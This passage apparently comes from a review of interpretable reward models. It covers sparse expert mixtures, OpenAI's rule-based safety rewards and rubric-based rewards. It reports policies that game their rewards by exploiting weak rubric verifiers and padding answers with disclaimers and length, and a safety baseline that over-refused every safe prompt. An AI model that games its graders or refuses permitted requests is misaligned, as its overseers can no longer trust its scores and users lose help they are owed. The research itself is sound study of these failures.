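The result also depends on the settings. In single runs, doubling the coefficients for sparsity and balance cut purity from 85.6% to 54.8%, and removing the diversity term cut it to 43.2%. A developer working with ordinary data would have no hidden categories against which to measure purity, so could not detect the problem this way.

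### Steering the experts

Wang and colleagues next changed the routing weights by hand. They trained ten experts on RPR with the relevant criterion written into each prompt, then removed the criterion for testing. For each of 17 criteria, they picked the expert whose highest-weighted prompts most often included that criterion, raised its weight to between 0.25 and 1, and reduced the other weights to compensate.

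They measured the share of verdicts this corrected among those the model got wrong with the expert removed. At full weight the share passed 60%, and averaged over all weights it was 4.2 points above the best baseline. An expert that guessed at random would correct about half of the wrong verdicts at full weight, but it would also turn about half of the right ones wrong. Wang and colleagues report that few right verdicts changed, so the experts did better than guessing.

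Randomly chosen experts from the sparse mixture also changed many verdicts, so part of the effect comes from differences between experts, and only the rest from identifying the right one. With ten experts for 17 criteria, some criteria had to share an expert.

### Describing and recombining the experts

Most preference data has no known categories, so someone has to describe the experts after training. Wang and colleagues trained 20 experts on comparisons from preference-700K, a large mixed collection. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 prompts with the highest routing weights and asked what the prompts had in common. One description was "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem".

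Fidelity measures how well a description predicts its expert's behaviour on new examples. Another language model judged whether each of 200 test prompts fitted the description, and fidelity is the correlation between those yes-or-no judgements and the routing weights. The average was 0.38 for the sparse mixture, 0.29 for the ordinary one and 0.15 for MiCRo. A correlation of 0.38 means that the description accounts for only about 14% of the variation in an expert's weight. One description, about technical advice in software engineering, had a fidelity of −0.19. The experts also had fewer than twenty distinct roles, since the weights of two experts on harmful requests had a correlation of 0.96.

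Separate experts are useful if a developer can recombine them to suit a new user. Wang and colleagues froze the experts and retrained only the router, using 50 examples of each of seven RPR criteria. The method, called Hedge, which Shen and colleagues had used in MiCRo, sets a target for each example:

new weight_k ∝ old weight_k × exp(−loss_k / τ)

With τ at 0.001, a difference of 0.01 in loss changes the ratio of two weights by a factor of about 22,000, so nearly all the weight goes to whichever expert has the lowest loss on that example. If the experts all produce similar judgments, choosing among them helps little.

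The sparse mixture's accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the ordinary mixture gained 9.6 points. Reweighting ArmoRM's named scores gained only 0.6 points. The sparse mixture's advantage varied with the backbone and the training data, which in one case came from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Another baseline was HyRe, an ensemble of twenty reward models with adjustable weights.

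| Backbone and training data | Ordinary mixture | Sparse mixture | HyRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, preference-700K | 53.5% (+9.6) | 72.1% (+25.8) | 49.5% (+6.0) |
| Qwen 8B, preference-700K | 65.9% (+21.5) | 80.2% (+36.1) | 47.9% (+3.7) |
| Llama 3B, LMArena | 78.7% (+16.4) | 79.2% (+21.8) | 80.0% (+17.0) |

On LMArena the sparse mixture still had the largest gain, but it started lower than the others and finished level with them. Separate experts seem to help most when a reward model is far from what the new user wants after its original training.

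Knowing which expert gained weight is of limited use. Retraining for factual accuracy favoured an expert on summarising and extracting information, as one might expect. Retraining for innovativeness favoured an expert on questions with "a factual error, logical fallacy, or absurd premise". Wang and colleagues consider such matches plausible, but the second would have been hard to predict.

They also trained policies on two of the adapted rewards and compared them with a policy trained on the unadapted reward. In comparisons judged by a language model, the adapted policy won by 53.0% to 45.5% on creativity and by 52.0% to 44.5% on scientific rigour, with similar results for overall quality. Each comparison used 200 prompts, so a margin of about 15 answers could easily be due to chance.

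### Contribution contrast

All of these descriptions leave out what an expert rewards in an answer, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. The router receives only the prompt, so its weights show only which prompts the expert handles. A person who reads "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" doesn't learn whether the expert favours correct proofs or long ones.

Two months later, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, proposed a replacement called CoCo, short for contribution contrast. For expert k and a pair of answers,

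Δc_k = π_k(prompt) × (r_k(chosen answer) − r_k(rejected answer))

The sum of Δc_k over all the experts equals the difference between the two rewards, so its sign shows which answer the reward model prefers. Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.9 and scores the chosen answer 0.1 higher, while another has a weight of 0.1 and scores it 2 lower. Their contributions are 0.09 and −0.20, so the reward model prefers the rejected answer. The second expert determined this preference, even though the first had a much larger routing weight.

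To describe an expert, CoCo takes the ten validation pairs with the largest absolute contributions and gives a language model both answers, noting which one the expert favoured. Wang and colleagues also changed the training so that the sparsity, balance and diversity terms apply to contributions instead of routing weights.

The new descriptions are much closer to what an inspector needs. One expert trained on Reddit data favours "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies". Another, trained on preference-700K, favours "Lengthy, conversational elaborations rather than concise, direct answers", which describes the old bias toward length. However, three of the twenty experts trained on preference-700K share the same description, about following format constraints. Each description is based on ten pairs, so a preference that rarely produces a large contribution could go unnoticed.

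Wang and colleagues compared CoCo with their earlier method using twenty experts and five training runs. They measured fidelity with Spearman's rank correlation, whereas the earlier paper used Pearson's, so the fidelity figures in the two papers are not comparable. The last four rows use only the pairs that rank highest for each expert, from the top 1% to the top 10%.

| | preference-700K, routing | preference-700K, CoCo | Reddit, routing | Reddit, CoCo |
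|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy | 84.4% | 83.6% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| Fidelity | 0.264 | 0.357 | 0.344 | 0.421 |
| Expert agrees with full model | 87.9% | 97.4% | 61.6% | 92.9% |
| Removing expert flips verdict | 0.64% | 1.29% | 2.18% | 7.23% |
| Expert's accuracy | 78.3% | 94.4% | 52.2% | 85.1% |
| Advantage over other experts | 17.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

CoCo's descriptions predict the experts' behaviour better on both datasets, but its accuracy is one or two points lower. The Reddit results also weaken the earlier case for specialised experts. With twenty experts instead of five, the sparse mixture's experts were right on only 52.2% of the pairs that the router most strongly assigned to them, just above the 50% expected by chance.

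### Removing an expert

The removal test comes closest to measuring whether the expert described to a reader determines which answer the reward model prefers. Even with CoCo, removing the expert changed the preferred answer on only 1.3% of the expert's top-ranked pairs from preference-700K and 7.2% of those from Reddit. A description of the expert may therefore be accurate even though the model's preference rarely depended on that expert alone.

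The experts may still have influence. The verdict is the sign of a sum, so removing one expert flips it only if the others combined favour the other answer. On preference-700K, CoCo's experts were right on 94.4% of their top-ranked pairs, and the other experts averaged about 93% on the same pairs. These were probably easy pairs on which most experts agreed, and removing one of twenty experts that agree doesn't change the verdict. The test also ignores the size of the reward, which matters in policy training. An expert that adds a little to the reward for every long answer could push a policy toward longer answers without flipping any verdicts.

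High agreement between an expert and the full model is no better as evidence. When Wang and colleagues left out all three added terms, the experts became near copies of one another, so agreement rose to 99.8% and removing an expert flipped 0.02% of verdicts.

The flip rate also varies erratically with the number of experts. On Reddit, CoCo's was 6.6% with five experts, 0.06% with ten, 7.9% with twenty and 0.5% with thirty. The earlier method reached 26.7% with five experts, so each expert may have more influence in a smaller mixture. CoCo's way of choosing examples did not raise the rate. In the same trained model, pairs chosen by contribution flipped 7.9% of the time and pairs chosen by routing weight flipped 8.3%, so the improvement over the earlier method came from the change in training.

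To correct such a reward model, Shen and colleagues suggest switching off any expert that gives unusually high scores to harmful answers. This would work if only that expert preferred harmful answers. If the other experts share the preference, most verdicts would stay the same, and the developer would have removed the expert that made the problem visible.

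## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: written rules checked one at a time

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first wrote down what a safe answer should look like, then had a language model check each point and computed part of the reward from the results. By contrast, the experts in a sparse mixture get their descriptions only after training, and the descriptions often fit badly.

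OpenAI turned to written rules for practical reasons. When annotators ranked answers to people who mentioned self-harm, some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help someone in another country. Removing such a preference from a reward model can require collecting labels again, and the policy behind the labels keeps changing. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, complained in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that by the end of long discussions about a policy, "the policy may have already evolved".

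### From a policy to a score

Mu and colleagues started from a sample safety policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy assigns each kind of request one of three responses. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, meant for people who may harm themselves, also acknowledges how the person feels and gently encourages them to seek help. All other requests get a proper answer, including those that only touch on a dangerous subject, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

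They then broke the policy into 21 propositions, which are short true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology, judges the user, or contains disallowed content. A language model called the grader checks one proposition at a time and answers yes or no. The method uses the probability of a "yes", so a doubtful case gets a middling value. Mu and colleagues split the policy up this way because they had found that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they apply a long policy.

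Rules combine the propositions into five classes, ranging from ideal answers to answers with disallowed content. An ideal hard refusal, for example, apologises, states that the model can't comply and adds nothing else. Multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, and rescaling the results, gives a probability for each class. Propositions and classes together supply 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of response, and the total reward is

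R_total = R_helpful + w_1 × φ_1 + w_2 × φ_2 + … + w_N × φ_N

where φ_i is the value of feature i and w_i its weight. R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model, trained on comparisons in which people judged only helpfulness.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer that gave the user what they wanted. The rules determine how the four should rank, and each pair of unequal answers contributes

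loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The only human labels in the whole procedure were for 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

### A rule change, worked through

In an invented case, a request calls for a hard refusal. Answer A is a short refusal, answer B refuses but also urges the user to seek professional help, and answer C complies. The three propositions have weights of +1 for an apology, −1 for urging professional help and −4 for disallowed content.

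| | Apology | Urges help | Disallowed content | Score from rules | Helpfulness reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | −3.80 | 2.00 | −1.80 |

The helpfulness reward alone would rank C first and A last, and the rules reverse that order. But A leads B by only 0.35, so this pair still has a loss of 0.65, and fitting would lower the weight for urging help to about −1.7 if the other weights stayed fixed.

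Suppose the policy team now decides that such requests should get a soft refusal. OpenAI's rules require a soft refusal to encourage professional help, whereas doing so counts against a hard refusal. The team changes the rule, ranks the synthetic answers again and refits the weights, without collecting new preferences from annotators. If the weight for encouraging help is now +1, the totals become 1.12 for A, 2.57 for B and −1.60 for C, so B now ranks first and C stays last.

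### Safety and over-refusal

Mu and colleagues tested the method by using PPO to train three models comparable in size to GPT-4. One baseline learned from helpfulness data alone. Another also learned from human safety data, for which annotators who knew the safety policy well rated four answers to each safety prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. The third model was trained on the helpfulness reward plus the rule-based reward.

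A policy can avoid unsafe answers by refusing everything, so the evaluation also counted refusals of harmless requests (over-refusals). In the human evaluation, members of the research team judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them. Other tests used unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and harmless prompts from XSTest that sound alarming, such as one asking how to kill a Python process.

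| | Helpfulness data only | Human safety data | Rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe, human evaluation | 93.6% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Not over-refusing, human evaluation | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of the two) | 95.8 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| Not unsafe, WildChat, judged by OpenAI's propositions | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| Not unsafe, WildChat, judged by Llama Guard 2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
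| Not over-refusing, XSTest | 100.0% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The rule-based reward removed most of the unsafe answers while adding very few over-refusals. Mu and colleagues call its safety "comparable" to that of the human-data baseline, which seems generous. On WildChat it left about 4% of answers unsafe, against 0.2% for the baseline, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, also flagged about four times as many unsafe answers as it did for the baseline. The F1 score doesn't reflect this difference because it gives refusing a baseball question the same weight as providing working malware. The rule-based policy's F1 lead over the helpfulness-only policy is also small enough to be chance, although its lead on WildChat is not.

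After its first training run, the human-data baseline refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. The annotators had seldom included a refusal among the bad answers to safe prompts, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of that training set. Mu and colleagues corrected the data by adding refusals by hand, and the table shows the corrected baseline. The error could not have arisen this way with rules, because the grader penalises any refusal of a safe prompt that the policy produces in training.

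Rules can also correct an overcautious reward model without retraining it. For a smaller policy, adding the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human safety data cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points. Mu and colleagues trained policies on the corrected rewards, so this is stronger evidence than a change in scores on fixed answers. They also found little change in their main policy's results on four tests of general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the main policy scored 74.4%, compared with 75.9% for the helpfulness-only policy.

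A policy may fail to learn a rule even when the rule is correct. Under the default settings, the style of soft refusals was poor. Mu and colleagues improved it by including more prompts that called for soft refusals, without changing the rules.

### An earlier version fitted to human choices

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had already built a whole reward from questions put to a language model. The model rated each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as whether it was factually correct, biased or easy to read, and the answer's length made a fourteenth. Go and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which here is just the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum as the score:

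P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ_1 × (r_1(A) − r_1(B)) + … + λ_14 × (r_14(A) − r_14(B)))

where r_i is the rating on feature i and λ_i its weight. They fitted these weights to comparisons in preference datasets, so the weights estimate what people happened to favour. OpenAI's weights enforce a policy that somebody wrote.

Go and colleagues wanted a reward that would be more robust to optimisation. To test robustness, they treated an existing reward model as the true standard (the "gold" model) and trained new preference models on its outputs. For each prompt, they then generated n answers and kept the one the new model scored highest. Raising n selects more strongly for a high score from the new model, and if that model is sound, the gold score should rise too. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores as n grows, on conversations with an assistant (HH-RLHF) and on Stanford Human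 Preferences.

| | HH-RLHF | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference model | 0.665 | 0.057 |
| Compositional, rated by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Compositional, rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 |

On the second dataset, picking the ordinary model's top-scoring answer from a larger set had almost no consistent relation to true quality. The compositional models did much better, probably because a model with only fourteen weights can't easily learn the quirks of a dataset. When Go and colleagues trained two compositional models on separate halves of the data, the two continued to agree closely on the selected answers, while two ordinary models increasingly disagreed. The figures for the GPT-3.5 version overstate its relative performance, because it was tested with at most 16 answers per prompt and the others with up to 256. No one trained a policy on these rewards.

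It's less clear that the improvement came from splitting the judgement into features. Go and colleagues had Claude 2 compare the answer each reward model rated best of 16 with one picked at random. On HH-RLHF, the ordinary model's choices won 58.8% of the time and the compositional model's won 74.2%. Both models used Flan-T5. But choosing answers by asking Flan-T5 only how helpful each one was gave a win rate of 70.7%. The other thirteen features added 3.5 points, about the size of the standard error, so most of the gain came from prompting a language model instead of fine-tuning it on a small dataset.

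The weights are also a poor guide to what people value. With GPT-3.5's ratings, helpfulness had the largest weight on HH-RLHF, 0.246, and readability had 0.184. With Flan-T5's ratings, for the same questions and human choices, helpfulness fell to 0.037 and readability to −0.120. Most of the features correlate with one another, so the regression can move weight between them without fitting the data much worse. ArmoRM's gate can do the same with helpfulness and correctness.

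### What the rules leave out of sight

OpenAI's weights need similarly careful interpretation. An apology affects the reward through its own weight and through the probability that the answer is ideal, so neither weight alone shows the apology's full effect. The fitted weights also depend on what the helpfulness reward model already scores highly, so a large weight for apologies might mean only that this model gives them low scores. Mu and colleagues also tried simple hand-set weights, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for disallowed content. These generally produced more over-refusals than fitted weights. When multiplied by ten, the hand-set weights made the policy about as safe as the human-data baseline, with far fewer over-refusals.

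The grader is a language model, so its reasons for answering "yes" are as hidden as any other language model's, but its accuracy can be measured. On answers the researchers had labelled, the largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average, ranging from 82.9% on whether an answer fully complied to 99.6% on threatening language. The smallest was right 43.8% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests even though the written rules were identical, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the rules alone. OpenAI's automated evaluation used the same propositions as the training and could therefore miss the grader's mistakes, which makes the human evaluation better evidence. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* warns that moving safety checks from people to models can reduce human oversight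 and amplify a biased grader's errors.

Any quality that no proposition covers still depends on the helpfulness reward. In the worked example, the original rules scored A 0.95 higher than B. If the helpfulness reward had favoured B by more than that, B would have won, and the rules would not have explained why. Mu and colleagues tried dropping the helpfulness reward on safety prompts, but over-refusals rose slightly. The rules can therefore help outweigh the hidden preferences that their writers anticipated, but they cannot guarantee that the total reward has no hidden preferences.

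OpenAI has since looked for such preferences. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that its reward models "can learn behaviors we do not fully understand". They trained a language model to write scoring guides that would lead a judge to the same verdicts as a given reward model. Under one guide, written for a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences, concrete output scored highly "even if minor inaccuracies" came with it, and accepting the user's premise scored higher than questioning it. Guides for this reward model matched its verdicts on only roughly 76% of new pairs. The researchers also say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a guide and training on the edited guide would give a better policy.

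### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI used an early form of the method in its first GPT-4 model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how GPT-4 itself sorted answers into categories, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content, which were then used to set an extra reward during PPO. OpenAI later said that it had used rule-based rewards in its safety training since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini, and that it would keep using them.

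OpenAI describes a different method for its newer o-series models, which reason before answering. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a reward model with access to the written safety policies, which the model being trained also learns to reason about. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* stated that this approach "significantly improves on earlier safety training methods". A grader that can reason may no longer need a policy split into single questions, but people then lose the list of separate results and weights.

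For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

With rule-based rewards, a high enough helpfulness reward can outweigh any penalty. Answer C in the example would beat A if its helpfulness reward rose above about 4.8. When the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied instead, a safety score of 0 makes the reward 0 however helpful the answer is. The 2024 rules also required a hard refusal to contain only an apology and a statement of inability, while the evaluation of GPT-5 gives a bare refusal the lowest grade for helpfulness and rewards safe alternatives. Yuan and colleagues discuss rule-based rewards as related work and credit them with finer control over specific clauses of a policy, but do not say whether GPT-5's training still included them.

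*RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of models that operate software tools, uses fixed rules as a baseline for its own method. The baseline reward is built on three yes-or-no checks: whether the model called any tool, whether every tool it called was on a safe list, and whether it refused. The model can earn the reward on a harmful request only by refusing and calling no tool. If the request is harmless, any tool call passes the check, even one that doesn't suit the request. Mu and colleagues expected trouble with tasks such as writing a good essay, where explicit rules are hard to define. Other researchers have responded by writing separate criteria for each prompt.

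## Rubrics as rewards: a separate checklist for every prompt

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer. OpenAI's shared rules work for refusals, but good answers to different medical questions have little in common. Since 2025, researchers have trained policies using a separate rubric for each prompt, so a person can read the criteria that were supposed to determine the reward for that prompt.

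### Writing and marking a rubric

Experts can write rubrics by hand, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. That is too slow for a training set with tens of thousands of prompts, so in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI had language models write the rubrics. They gave GPT-4o (for medicine) or o3-mini (for science) a question and a reference answer, and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to make sense by itself, so that a judge could check it without knowing the subject. Each also got one of four labels: essential, important, optional or pitfall (a likely mistake). The two datasets have about 20,000 prompts each, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt.

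One of the medical questions concerns a 65 kg man with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of the dose), but correcting acidosis that quickly is dangerous, so the reference answer recommends about 150. Three of the seven criteria in the rubric are enough to show how scoring works:

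- The answer applies the formula correctly (weight 5).
- The answer recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours (weight 5).
- The answer fails to mention the risk of correcting too fast (weight −1).

A language model called the verifier reads the question, the answer and the criteria, and marks each criterion 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The third criterion describes a fault, so a good answer gets a 0 on it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the marks into a reward between 0 and 1 with the formula

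R = [sum over positive criteria of w_k × g_k + sum over negative criteria of |w_k| × (1 − g_k)] / sum over all criteria of |w_k|

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and g_k the verifier's mark. Here are three invented answers to the acidosis question.

| | Formula (+5) | 150 mEq (+5) | Omits risk (−1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, with no calculation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6/11 = 0.55 |
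| B: calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/11 = 0.45 |
| C: calculates 780 mEq, recommends 150, says nothing of the risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10/11 = 0.91 |

Answer B is dangerous, yet A scores only 0.09 higher. If B added a sentence about the risk of correcting too fast, the two would tie. The rubric's other four criteria wouldn't reliably separate the two, because they give 4 points for explaining why the first dose should be partial and up to 8 for showing the arithmetic, using the patient's data and interpreting the base deficit.

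The papers in this area mostly train the policy with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 16, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If A, B and C were the whole group, their advantages would be −0.46, −0.93 and +1.39. Suppose B mentions 150 mEq in passing and the verifier wrongly credits it with recommending that dose. This single error raises B's reward to 0.91 and its advantage to +0.71, so training makes the dangerous answer more likely.

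### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of combining the criteria. In the explicit version, the verifier marks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. They set the weights by label (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls) and reworded the pitfalls so that avoiding one earned credit. In the implicit version, the verifier reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10.

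"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The implicit version did best, scoring up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings without a rubric. A generic checklist applied to every prompt did worse than the separate rubrics because it missed criteria specific to each question.

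The version that worked best is also harder to inspect, since nobody can see how the verifier weighed the criteria against each other. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret, but found them hard to tune.

A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
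| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Training with rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer worked about as well as training with the reference answers themselves, and using the reference answers to write the rubrics raised the score by another four points. Model-written rubrics also worked about as well as rubrics written by physicians. However, GPT-4o-mini scored responses both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have received inflated scores. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't have this problem.

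The weights and the pitfalls mattered little. Removing the labels from the rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were poor, because writing a useful one means anticipating how a model will fail. Some of the other criteria were poor too. One science question is about the solubility of boric acid and the effect of "immulcifiers", presumably emulsifiers. The reference answer is one sentence about solubility, so o3-mini had to supply the other six criteria itself, and one of them requires an explanation of immulcifiers.

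Model developers have adopted the method. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes training a language model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Each question has its own rubrics, which evolve during training, and the judge can give half marks. Rubrics also help developers decide what to train next. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the strongest model met every expert-written criterion on only 40.4% of tasks, and the separate marks showed which requirements it had missed.

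### Four training runs and a panel of judges

In May 2026, another team at Scale AI, which included three of the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, studied what happens when a policy trains on rubrics for a long time. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on about 12,500 medical prompts and twice on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as a strong one. The settings were otherwise identical. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics.

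Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics to check the verifiers. This panel had no influence on training. On answers the policy gave before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy according to its verifier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

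exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Under the weak verifier, their rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

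The rate covers only new credits, so a rate of 65% does not mean that two-thirds of the policy's total reward was undeserved. The policies did improve at first. On HealthBench, the medical policy with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while its training reward kept rising. The policy with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and stayed about there.

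The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, similar to how well human experts agree with one another on such tasks. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80. GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only four to six points lower. This gap became serious in training because the policy could keep moving toward answers that the verifier got wrong. A developer who chose a verifier by its accuracy on existing answers would therefore underestimate the risk of training with it.

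Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had the policy write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [log P(answer given prompt) − log P(answer given prompt and rubric)]

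The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward. The weak verifier's reward never provided such a signal to stop training.

The same test showed that the policy had learned to anticipate little of the rubric. The untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the medical rubric, whereas the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

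### How the verifiers went wrong

Together, the four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the verifier credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the verifier's and the panel's explanations, then wrote one sentence on why the verifier had failed. Another model then sorted the cases into three kinds.

| Error | What the verifier did | Share |
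|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | Gave full credit when the answer met only part of a criterion | 36.0% |
| Implicit content | Credited a claim or reason that the answer never stated | 34.6% |
| Imprecise matching | Accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic | 29.4% |

Most of the errors in the first row occurred when a criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. The acidosis rubric has a similar criterion, which requires the answer to use the patient's weight and three blood values. Many of these rubrics combined the kind of narrow questions that OpenAI had deliberately kept separate.

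The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics, not from quirks of one model. Both verifiers are OpenAI models, though, so testing a wider range of models would make the case stronger.

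A more direct experiment shows that verifiers can credit an answer that lacks what the criterion requires. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied the criterion from 1,000 answers that a verifier had credited, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of them, and the much newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general statements and kept the required content, the two verifiers credited 93.1% and 95.0%. Some of the deletions may have been incomplete, but the required content clearly made much less difference than it should have. In one case, the criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the verifier marked it as met although the model had said only that guidelines differ between regions.

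### What the rubrics left out

Even with a perfect verifier, a policy can exploit what the rubric fails to mention. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers with those of the original model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without them.

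The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved completeness but made everything else worse, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The pattern held in all four runs, but overall quality fell less with the strong verifier (roughly 1 point in medicine and 0.3 in science) than with the weak one (2.3 and 1.7).

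The likely cause is how the rubrics distribute weight. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and 8.6% went to avoiding faults, such as false statements. During training, the policy's score on the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The score for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but a policy can raise it by adding the same sentence to every answer. Faults are harder to cover in a rubric than required facts because nobody can list every way an answer might mislead.

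This explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by training on rubrics with more weight on faults, and they ran each configuration only once. The judges "without rubrics" also had instructions that disfavoured long answers. They had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. As the policy met more of the content criteria, its answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not rise. The trained policy seems to have made more mistakes mostly because it said more, though the additional false statements would still leave a patient worse off.

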